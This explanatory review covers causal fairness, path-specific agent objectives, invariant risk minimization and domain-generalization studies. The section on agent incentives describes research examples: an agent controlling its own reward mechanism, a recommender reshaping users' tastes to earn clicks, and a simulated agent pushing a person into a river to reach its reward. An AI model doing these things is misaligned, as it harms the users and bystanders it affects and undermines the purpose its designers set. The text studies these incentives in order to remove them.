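A separate theorem explains the lottery. In a simple example, applicants belong to group A or group B and score high or low on a test, and high scorers in group A have the best chance of admission, 90%. Counterfactual fairness requires that their average chance would also have been 90% had they belonged to group B, where some of them would have scored high and others low. Nobody has a chance above 90%, so the average can reach 90% only if high and low scorers in group B both have a chance of exactly 90%. Everyone in group A would have scored either high or low in group B, so everyone in group A must also have a chance of 90%.

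This argument holds only if changing an applicant's race could turn any score into any other score. If the college also recorded age, and race did not influence age, the policy could depend on age but still not on the score. A path-specific requirement that forbids the causal path through the test can also prevent the college from using the scores.

The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If belonging to group A lowers every applicant's score by exactly 50 points, the college can set group A's cut-off 50 points lower and satisfy the requirement. Kusner and colleagues assumed constant shifts in the more accurate of their two fair law-school models. Nilforoshan and colleagues think the real effects of race on test scores vary too much for this assumption to hold. Data can rule out a constant shift, for instance if scores are more spread out in one group, but even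 a perfect fit would not prove that the shift is constant.

### The defenders' answers

Ricardo Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness, defends it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He doesn't discuss this theorem, but several of his arguments are relevant to it.

He distinguishes predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness was meant to constrain predictions, and a college can combine a fair prediction with other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. This answers part of the complaint about diversity, but it does not solve the lottery problem, because the averaging argument applies equally to a predicted score that depends only on race and the test result. That prediction would have to be the same for everyone, so the college would have little to combine with its other aims.

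Silva also questions the outcome the college is trying to maximize. Suppose a woman with a disability that halves her study time and a man without one both score 70. She would have scored 80 without the disability, and he would have scored 60 with it. A fair predictor that averages each person's two scores gives her 75 and him 65. Her chance of graduating may still be lower than his, because the disability will also make college harder for her. Silva accepts this but objects to treating the outcome as inevitable. He suggests that institutions could bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a programme that suits the student better.

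That is a reason not to judge policies by graduation numbers, and anyone who rejects that measure can also reject the theorem's conclusion. But the fair policies also admitted fewer students from the disadvantaged group than the alternatives did, and that finding is harder to dismiss. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and choose the policy with the best expected consequences, including diversity. They concede that this requires estimating the effects of each decision and finding out what people value.

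### Whether sex has separate effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graph itself. Structural causal models assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. The 44% in step 3 depends on this assumption, because it describes women who choose departments as men do while the departments still treat them as women. They argue that the pattern of department choices is part of what being a woman means in this society, so if women applied to mathematics as often as men, sex would mean something different, and we would have no reason to expect departments to treat women as they do now.

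They compare this with religion. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. But these practices and beliefs help make up Catholicism, so it is unclear what effect "Catholic" could have by itself when they are all held fixed. They call such relations constitutive rather than causal.

The argument also has a moral side. Rejecting applicants for their attached earlobes is irrational, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. If social meaning makes discrimination wrong, a model that measures sex apart from its social connections may be measuring the wrong thing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want diagrams that show what makes up a social category. They describe what such diagrams should do but don't work one out for Berkeley, so a builder could not yet use their proposal to constrain a model.

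Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by treating an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes. Each change may be possible even if making all of them together is not. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job application. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that a causal model at least makes the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit. Neither point establishes which features are part of race as a category and which are its effects.

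Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that race may be partly made up of things like names and schooling, but they put race and its constituents in separate models and require modularity only within each model. One of their examples is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model contains crimson and scarlet, and a coarser one contains only red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, yet both models correctly describe what makes the bird peck.

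The coarser model works only if every way of making the change has the same effect. For the bird, going from crimson to cyan must have the same effect as going from scarlet to turquoise. Race may not meet this condition. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names on otherwise comparable résumés. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, might have a different effect from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". Mossé and colleagues say that one would then have to combine the effects into one number, and that moral views about discrimination should inform how to do so.

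Their reply shows that causal models can represent a socially constructed category, but not that every graph containing one is valid. If department choice is part of what constitutes sex, it belongs in the detailed model, and the original split into 8 and 15 points can no longer be used.

Mossé and colleagues also accept that the choice of what to vary is partly moral, and illustrate this with *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case. An employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The two sides could agree on how the employer would have treated each woman and still disagree about whether to hold sexual orientation fixed.

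### An agent that gains nothing by changing its users

Path restrictions can also apply to agents, systems that choose actions to maximize a reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) uses causal graphs with special nodes for decisions and rewards to model both a classifier that should not use a job applicant's ethnicity and an agent that should not take control of its own reward mechanism. In these graphs, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable if a directed path runs from its action through that variable to the reward.

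When a recommender system is rewarded for every click, one causal path from its recommendations to its reward runs through its users' preferences. It can therefore earn more by making their tastes more predictable. Penalizing bad changes would require specifying which preferences people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive instead. It calls a part of the world, such as users' preferences, delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The agent then maximizes only the effect of its actions on reward that does not pass through the delicate part.

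For each possible action, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a default action, and work out how the delicate variables would develop if the agent took it.
2. Simulate the action under consideration, but give the delicate variables the values from step 1.
3. Add up the rewards in this simulation, and choose the action with the highest total.

Suppose a recommender can show a user football or gossip today. The user clicks on football with probability 0.6 and on gossip with probability 0.5. Seeing gossip today would raise the chance of a click on gossip tomorrow to 0.9, whereas seeing football would leave the user's tastes unchanged. A user who clicks today always returns tomorrow, and one who doesn't click returns half the time. Tomorrow the recommender will show whichever topic the user is more likely to click. The default action is to show football.

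| Invented figures | Football today | Gossip today |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks today | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the user returns | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a click on return, with the tastes that the action produces | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Expected clicks over both days | 1.08 | 1.175 |
| Chance of a click on return, with the default tastes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Path-specific objective | 1.08 | 0.95 |

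Ordinary training favours gossip because gossip changes the user's tastes. The path-specific objective excludes that effect, so it favours football. It still includes the effect of today's click on whether the user returns, because the designer in this example considers earning loyalty legitimate.

An agent penalized for changing delicate variables, such as people's tastes, might try to stop them from changing for other reasons. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to influence them, but can respond when they change. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. The experimenters make the agent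 act at random 10% of the time, and if the path-specific agent pushes the person by accident, it then takes the short path.

### What the designer must supply

The objective depends on several choices that the training data don't make for the designer:

- which variables are delicate
- the causal graph that connects them to everything else
- the default behaviour, and how the agent itself will act later on
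- a way to observe the delicate variables and predict how they would develop under the default behaviour

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the prediction. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the delicate variables normally change, or hold them at their present values.

They tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see, and that those who click become more likely to come back. At regular intervals, copies of the recommenders that scored best on the path-specific objective replaced those that scored worst. Over 100 runs, all three versions had similar accuracy to ordinary training but slowed the drift in users' preferences. Changes in users' loyalty were about the same as with ordinary training,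 as intended.

Preferences still drifted, however, and drifted somewhat even when a policy chose articles at random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation strengthens those preferences whether or not the recommender gains from it. Farquhar and colleagues call a system stable if such unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, and they know of no general way to prove that it is. If the articles a user finds most interesting are also radicalizing, a recommender could radicalize the user without any incentive to do so.

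Path-specific effects are also harder to identify for agents than in the Berkeley example. Farquhar and colleagues draw on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments cannot identify such an effect if the same variable transmits influence along both an allowed and a forbidden path. Whether a user returns tomorrow is such a variable, since it affects tomorrow's clicks directly and also determines what the user sees and comes to like. Educational opportunities are another in the admissions graph, if the college accepts their effect on preparation but not their direct effect on test scores. Experiments on users therefore cannot identify the recommender's path-specific effects beyond a single step. A simulator can calculate them because its programmers specified every equation, but the results apply to real users only as far as those equations do.

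Even with better equations, the designer would still have to decide what to protect. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate but not loyalty, and they describe the choice as a complicated ethical decision. A designer who worries about compulsive use could mark loyalty as delicate too. The recommender would then gain nothing from bringing people back, and in the invented example it would choose between football and gossip based only on today's clicks.

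## Coloured digits and the attempt to learn the permitted features from several environments

Someone had to name the forbidden feature or path and draw at least part of a causal graph for every requirement so far. Some researchers hope to avoid this by comparing data from several environments. If ink predicts cancer strongly at one clinic and weakly at another, while the lesion's appearance predicts it equally well at both, a learning method could detect the difference and use only the lesion's appearance.

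In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue that learning the permitted features from several environments suits images, where a graph over the recorded variables makes little sense because pixels don't cause one another. They also object to the habit of shuffling data from different sources together before training, since this destroys the information about which associations vary between sources.

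### Testing every set of features

The idea comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of structural causal models. Interventions on other variables leave the target's mechanism alone, so the distribution of the target given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, provided that nobody intervenes on the target itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to search for the causes:

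1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. Test whether the target has the same relation to those features in all environments. One version fits a regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance everywhere.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Return the features that appear in every remaining subset.

If the test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every returned feature is a direct cause of the target. The set of all direct causes is stable, so it passes the test with at least that probability. When it passes, it contains every returned feature, because a feature is returned only if it appears in every subset that passes.

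The guarantee makes the method conservative. With only one environment, the empty subset passes and the method returns no features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. The method also finds only causes, so it would not help the skin clinic, whose classifier has to use an effect of the disease.

### A penalty in place of the test

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is Arjovsky and colleagues' attempt to apply the idea to neural networks. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which extracts information from the input, and a classifier w, which turns that information into a prediction. The objective is to

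minimize Σ lossₑ(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments e,

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately. A representation that includes the ink fails this condition if the best way to use ink differs between clinics.

In one of their examples, x₁ causes y and y causes x₂. The noise in y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in x₂ always has variance 1. The best linear predictor that uses both features gives x₂ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. The best predictor that uses only x₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both environments and so meets the condition. Invariant causal prediction would reject even x₁, because the errors have a larger variance in the noisier environment.

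The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking a representation means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1:

minimize Σ [ lossₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of lossₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether the loss in an environment would fall if all the outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If a model relies on ink and learns from both clinics, its predictions will tend to be too cautious where ink is a strong sign of cancer and too confident where it is a weak one. Scaling the outputs would then reduce the loss at each clinic, so the model incurs a penalty. As in the review experiments, λ sets the penalty's strength.

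### The experiment with coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, with an error rate that depended on the environment.

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
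|---|---|---|---|
| Shape indicates the right label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour indicates the right label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Colour is therefore the better guide in training and a misleading one in the test. The results were:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
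| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The network with ordinary training relied mainly on colour. No rule based on colour and shape can be right more than 85% of the time on the pooled training data, so the network probably memorized some labels to reach its training accuracy of 87.4%. Compared with ordinary training, IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in training and about 50 points higher in the test, although colour was never specified as the unwanted feature.

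However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the researchers had used the test environment to choose IRM's settings. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, and on the whole IRM still did much better than ordinary training. But a hospital that wants a model for clinics it has no data from can only use the training data to choose the settings. Choosing them that way in this experiment would have produced a model with a higher test error than one that always outputs zero.

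Kamath and colleagues also cite a later comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, in which ordinary training with data augmentation performed as well as the methods designed for new environments.

### A penalty that increases reliance on colour

The practical penalty can also fail for a reason unrelated to tuning. Kamath and colleagues reduced the digit problem to two binary features, shape and colour, and a label of −1 or +1. Shape predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour did so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. In the test environment, colour was right only 10% of the time. This simplified setup let them calculate the ideal solution for each method, assuming unlimited data.

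| Expected squared error (halved) | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with the strongest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM outputs 0.8 or −0.8, depending only on the shape. IRMv1 outputs about ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree, so it relies on colour even more than ordinary training does.

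This predictor avoids the penalty because two errors cancel. In the first environment, the correct outputs would be about ±0.95 when the features agree and ±0.38 when they disagree. The predictor's outputs are slightly too far from zero in one case and too close to zero in the other, so scaling them all by the same factor would not help. The same happens in the second environment. Adding more environments, however many, doesn't reveal the problem if colour is right more than 72% of the time in each.

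With real networks and coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, which is better than the calculation predicts.

### How many environments are needed

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied the exact IRM objective with unlimited data. They assumed the input is a linear mixture of wanted features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and unwanted features, whose relation to the label varies across environments. They proved that IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than unwanted feature dimensions. Otherwise, its optimal solution relies on unwanted features.

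An invented example with two environments and two unwanted features shows why. Suppose the label shifts an image's colour by 2 units and its border by 1 unit in the first environment, and by 1 and 2 units in the second. Each feature has the same amount of random noise in both environments. Neither feature is stable, but the label shifts their sum by 3 units in both environments. A model that uses shape and this sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than one that uses shape alone. A third environment where both shifts are 2 units would rule out the sum.

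Two environments were enough for the original coloured digits, perhaps because colour is a single dimension. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic data to have far more unwanted dimensions than environments. They also show that a predictor using only unwanted features can satisfy the condition and make fewer training errors than the right predictor, if those features are informative enough.

If the input is a nonlinear mixture of the features, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the wanted features on inputs typical of the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is almost zero, but in a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the unwanted associations reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. This proves that a low penalty guarantees little about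 distant environments, but not that training would find such a contrived predictor.

The environments also have to differ in a way that reveals which features are unwanted. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of IRM on another set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. IRM was no better than ordinary training with either division, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. Each label seems to have had its own two colours. If so, colour identified the label in every environment, and comparing the environments could not have shown that colour was unwanted.

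### Learning without environment labels

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from, and several methods try to infer it. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their example has two equally large environments and two possible explanations of the data.

| | Shape indicates the right label | Colour indicates the right label |
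|---|---|---|
| Shape is the stable feature | 75% in both | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is the stable feature | 80% and 70% | 85% in both |

Once the environments are pooled, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85% under both explanations, and each combination of shape, colour and label is as common under one explanation as under the other. A learner that sees only the pooled data therefore cannot tell which feature to keep. Lin and colleagues prove that for nearly any pooled dataset, a different causal process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

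They confirmed this by building both datasets from real digits. One method they tested, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), first trains an ordinary model and then uses its outputs to split the data, on the assumption that the model relies on the unwanted feature.

| Test accuracy | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, environments inferred | 67.2% | 17.8% |
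| IRM, environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL works when the unwanted feature is easier to learn and fails badly when it isn't. IRM does well on both datasets because the environment labels provide information about which feature is unwanted.

Lin and colleagues propose using an additional variable, such as the time or place of each observation, and learning how to split the data by it. They prove that their method needs two conditions. The additional variable must provide no further information about the label once the wanted features are known, and for every unwanted feature, some split must change that feature's relation to the label.

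The choice of variable mattered in their experiments. When they trained a model to identify land cover from satellite data and tested it in Africa, ordinary training reached 58.3%, splitting by location 66.1%, and splitting by climate 62.5%. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

A builder who knows the unwanted feature can use it to form the groups, but this can fail too. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) shows that the groups must expose every useful part of the unwanted feature and contain the labels in equal proportions. EIIL did not meet the second condition on the sentence pairs of MNLI, where the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in another. Chen and colleagues also had to restrict their analysis to certain causal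 graphs, because even the wanted relation may differ between groups if a hidden common cause links the wanted and unwanted features and the unwanted feature also depends on the label.

### Whether a computer can find the stable features

The permitted features may be hard to find even when the data determine them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct datasets in which an exhaustive search would find the stable combination of features from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can. Two environments are enough for this construction. The proof assumes that a related problem, finding a predictive combination of a few features among very many, has no fast solution. The result also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that finding these features is as hard in ordinary image or text data.

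Their results on sample size are more useful in practice. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E × γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of wanted ones, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the unwanted associations differ between them. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling the differences cuts it to a quarter. If the associations don't differ at all, no amount of data is enough. In a simulation, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%.

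The benefit is harder to isolate on photographs. Zhou and colleagues trained models to recognize blond hair in a dataset where hair colour was associated with sex, and measured accuracy in the worst group. IRM raised this accuracy from 76% to 82% when the association was strong. When they removed the bias shared by the environments, ordinary training reached 89% and IRM 90%. They describe the second setting as more diverse, but the unwanted feature was also less useful there, which could explain most of the improvement. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst group and requires each example's group label, reached 85% in the first setting.

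### Recent results on text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for IRM. In each of three text datasets, the study created an unwanted association between the label and a feature in three ways: the label caused the feature, a common cause linked them, or selection linked them. The association varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test data. IRM had higher test accuracy than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but was 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training data. Its penalty worked for all three kinds of association, unlike the two penalties in the review experiments.

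They then turned to associations that occur in real biographies. The task was to tell two professions apart when people had the profession typical of their gender 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8% to only 47%, about what guessing would achieve.

One test used film reviews that mentioned actors. In training, reviews that mentioned Morgan Freeman were usually positive and those that mentioned Adam Sandler were usually negative. A strong penalty reduced the gap in accuracy between reviews with helpful and misleading names from 30 points to 6, but it also lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but left the model more reliant on the names than the strong one did.

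In all these experiments, the researchers constructed the environments so that the unwanted association varied and the wanted one did not. Grunenwald and colleagues describe an earlier study of MNLI in which using the dataset's natural genres as environments helped little, and constructing environments around a known bias helped more. They also trained only the last layer of a small language model, so larger models with every layer trained may behave differently.

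### Choosing environments is a causal claim

Peters and colleagues allow researchers to split a single dataset into environments, but only by a variable that the target does not influence. Suppose the skin clinic split its photographs by whether the patient later had cancer surgery. Nearly every lesion in the surgery group would be malignant, whatever it looked like. A lesion's appearance would then relate to cancer differently in each group, and an invariance method would discard it. To avoid this, somebody has to know that cancer leads to surgery.

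Splitting the data by clinic can fail in the same way. If cancer is more common at one clinic than another, the same look implies a different chance of cancer at each, just as the chance of cancer given ink changed with the cancer rate in the earlier example. IRM would then treat the look as unstable, even though the disease produces it by the same mechanism at both clinics. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced. Arjovsky and colleagues mention methods that compare the features among examples with the same label, but these fail if the mix of digits changes between environments. The builder therefore has to know whether the label causes the features and which mechanisms vary.

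A feature can also be stable across environments without being permitted. If every clinic marked suspicious lesions in the same way, ink would be a stable feature and IRM would not penalise a model for using it. Likewise, if engineering departments everywhere favoured men by the same amount, comparing universities would not show that a model should ignore sex.

A hospital that uses its clinics as environments assumes that they differ in how doctors mark and photograph lesions, but not in how common cancer is or what it looks like. With a selection diagram, the hospital would state the same kinds of assumption by including or omitting arrows. Using environments means it doesn't have to list every unwanted feature and how it arises, which is an advantage with photographs and text. But it still has to make an assumption about the wanted features without having listed them, and it needs enough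 clinics that differ in the right ways.

Choosing environments is therefore easier than drawing a graph mainly when the builder knows how the data sources differ but can't say what the model might exploit. When the builder can name the unwanted feature, removing it directly may work better, as it did on the coloured digits, where the greyscale model reached 73.0% accuracy in the test environment and IRM reached 66.9%.

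## Sixteen prediction tasks that compare causal features with all features

In the coloured digits, colour misleads a model in the test environment because the researchers coloured the images that way. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used data with no artificially added association. On 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they compared models trained only on causes of the target with models trained on every column in the table. If the target's mechanism is the same everywhere, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new environment.

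Each task holds out some environments for testing. The income task holds out New England, the task of predicting who votes holds out the South, and the unemployment task holds out people without a high school diploma. In a task about an online learning tool, the models must predict whether students at schools not seen in training will answer a question correctly.

### Sorting the features

Nobody has a complete causal graph for data like these, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They defined three groups:

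- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus those that may also be influenced by the target and those that plausibly influence it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue for the opposite direction.

The diabetes task has 25 features, and its environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt judged only four features causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal group has 17 features, which include those four as well as obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and similar features. Obesity is only arguably causal because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure,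 high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy. The other two features belong to no group.

Even the list of four is disputable, because a diabetes diagnosis might persuade a smoker to quit, which would make former smoking partly an effect of the diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt expected mistakes of this kind and later tested whether moving single features into or out of a group changed their conclusions.

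### The models and how they were compared

For each group of features, the researchers trained up to 23 types of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks designed for tabular data, general methods for handling distribution shifts, and causally motivated methods. The causally motivated methods included invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in loss between environments.

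Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each type and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the familiar environments. This avoids the tuning problem in the original coloured-digit experiment. They then compared the best combinations of accuracy in familiar and new environments that each group of features achieved. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 for the extra checks.

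### More features, better accuracy

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate in every task than models with only the smaller set of causal features. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

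Accuracy dropped no more between environments with all features than with the causal features, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly less. The only exception was predicting hospital deaths, where accuracy dropped less with the causal features because the model predicted the more common label for everyone.

The size of the advantage varied a lot. For diabetes, all the accuracies in the new environment were within two percentage points of each other, including the accuracy of a constant prediction. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without the disease, stayed below 60% for every group of features, compared with 50% for guessing. Diabetes is therefore a weak test of any theory about features. For income, the accuracies in New England ranged from about 60% to about 80%. The four causal features were age, gender, race and place of birth, which are unlikely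 to predict income as well as a table that also contains occupation, education and working hours.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features did no better than a constant prediction in familiar environments and sometimes did very badly in new ones. But in all five tasks, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment.

The aspirin example shows how this can happen. If the hospitals record smoking, a model restricted to causes of lung cancer can use only smoking. A model that also uses chest pain and aspirin is just as stable when prescribing changes and much more informative.

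None of the specialised causal methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough environments to run them. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data did no better. Invariant causal prediction found a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. The PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from independence tests, found causes in 4 of 14 tasks. One supposed cause of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which Nastl and Hardt reasonably regard as an effect.

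However, none of these methods starts from a graph that marks which mechanisms may change, so the experiments test the rule "use only causes" and some automatic substitutes for it, but not graph surgery, which would keep chest pain as a feature.

The one exception in these checks was the online learning task, where models did better at new schools when they didn't use the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, but perhaps schools differ in which skills they teach well, so that rounding is easy for students at one school and hard at another. Nastl and Hardt make a similar point about how a cause's effect can vary from place to place, using the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

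### How much an association has to change

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory", but they question whether its assumptions hold in data like these. The theorem they discuss requires that the features include all direct causes of the target and that environments differ only through interventions on the features. Under these conditions, the predictor based on the causes has the smallest worst-case loss over all such interventions, however large. Under milder interventions, another predictor may have a smaller loss.

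Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use a simulation to show when the advantage changes hands. A simple version of their equation is

y = x + s × r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is another feature, and s is 1 in training. Let x, r and the noise be independent, each with variance 1. With unlimited data, the model with both features predicts x + r and the causal model predicts x. Their mean squared errors in a new environment are (s − 1)² + 1 and s² + 1.

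| Value of s in the new environment | Both features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5 | 2 |

The association has to lose more than half its strength before leaving out r improves prediction. Machlanski and colleagues tested only s = 1 and s = −1, and the same models did better as in the table. But if the equation is read as the mechanism for y, then r is also a cause, and its effect reverses. The second model benefits because x is stable, whether or not x is a cause.

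The real shifts were not all mild. In the online learning task, the best accuracy fell from about 90% at familiar schools to below 70% at new ones. But accuracy can drop this much without the associations reversing, for example because the new students are harder to predict. In that case, leaving out informative features lowers accuracy further.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason all features might do best. They argue that if every environment is a reweighting of the same cases, the best classifier in one environment is the best in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. For example, the northern and southern hospitals contain the same combinations of aspirin, pain and cancer in different proportions, and a patient in pain who takes aspirin probably has cancer in the north but not in the south.

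### Causes missing from the table

Diabetes has causes other than sex, education, marital status and former smoking. When a cause is missing from the data, the relation between the target and the recorded causes can change from place to place.

Machlanski and colleagues examined Nastl and Hardt's plots for three tasks where the causal features had done especially badly. Several features labelled causal had some of the largest changes in their relation to the target, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many features labelled non-causal, that relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or some common causes were not recorded.

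This explains the results well but gives a builder little to act on. The plots compare familiar environments with the new one, and a builder who already has labelled data from the new environment can test both models there. The theory also guarantees stability only given all the causes together, so a single cause can look unstable even if it is correctly labelled as a cause.

In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues also attribute this to hidden common causes whose distribution varies between environments. They argue that non-causal features can help because they carry information about the hidden cause. For example, a person's rent may not influence their income, but it could indicate the state of the local economy, which does. They also measured accuracy in new environments using Nastl and Hardt's three nested groups of features.

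| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method was more accurate with the arguably causal features than with the causal features alone, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Adding the remaining features changed accuracy by less than 2 points and lowered it for three of the five methods. So the evidence against using only a short list of certain causes is stronger than the evidence for using every feature. Some of the arguably causal features are probably real causes that the cautious sorting rule left out of the causal group.

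### Protection against the worst case

The 16 tasks can't refute a guarantee about the worst case, because such a guarantee implies little about average performance and the tasks may not include anything close to the worst case. But the results suggest that someone building a model could give up accuracy for this protection many times without needing it.

A method inspired by the theory does not necessarily provide the protection either. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* reports the worst-case risk on coloured digits when the link between colour and label may change in any way. The risk was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for invariant risk minimization. If this risk is an error rate, all three did worse than a coin flip, which would have an error rate of 0.5.

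Large shifts are more likely when people respond to the model itself. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who change their features to get a favourable decision. Suppose borrowers with family support repay a loan if they earn at least $20,000, and others only if they earn at least $30,000. The bank can't see who has family support, so it lends to anyone who earns at least $30,000. Every applicant is able and willing to raise their income by up to $10,000 to qualify. Those who earn between $20,000 and $30,000 do so and repay. Those who earn less than $20,000 can't reach the threshold and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes.

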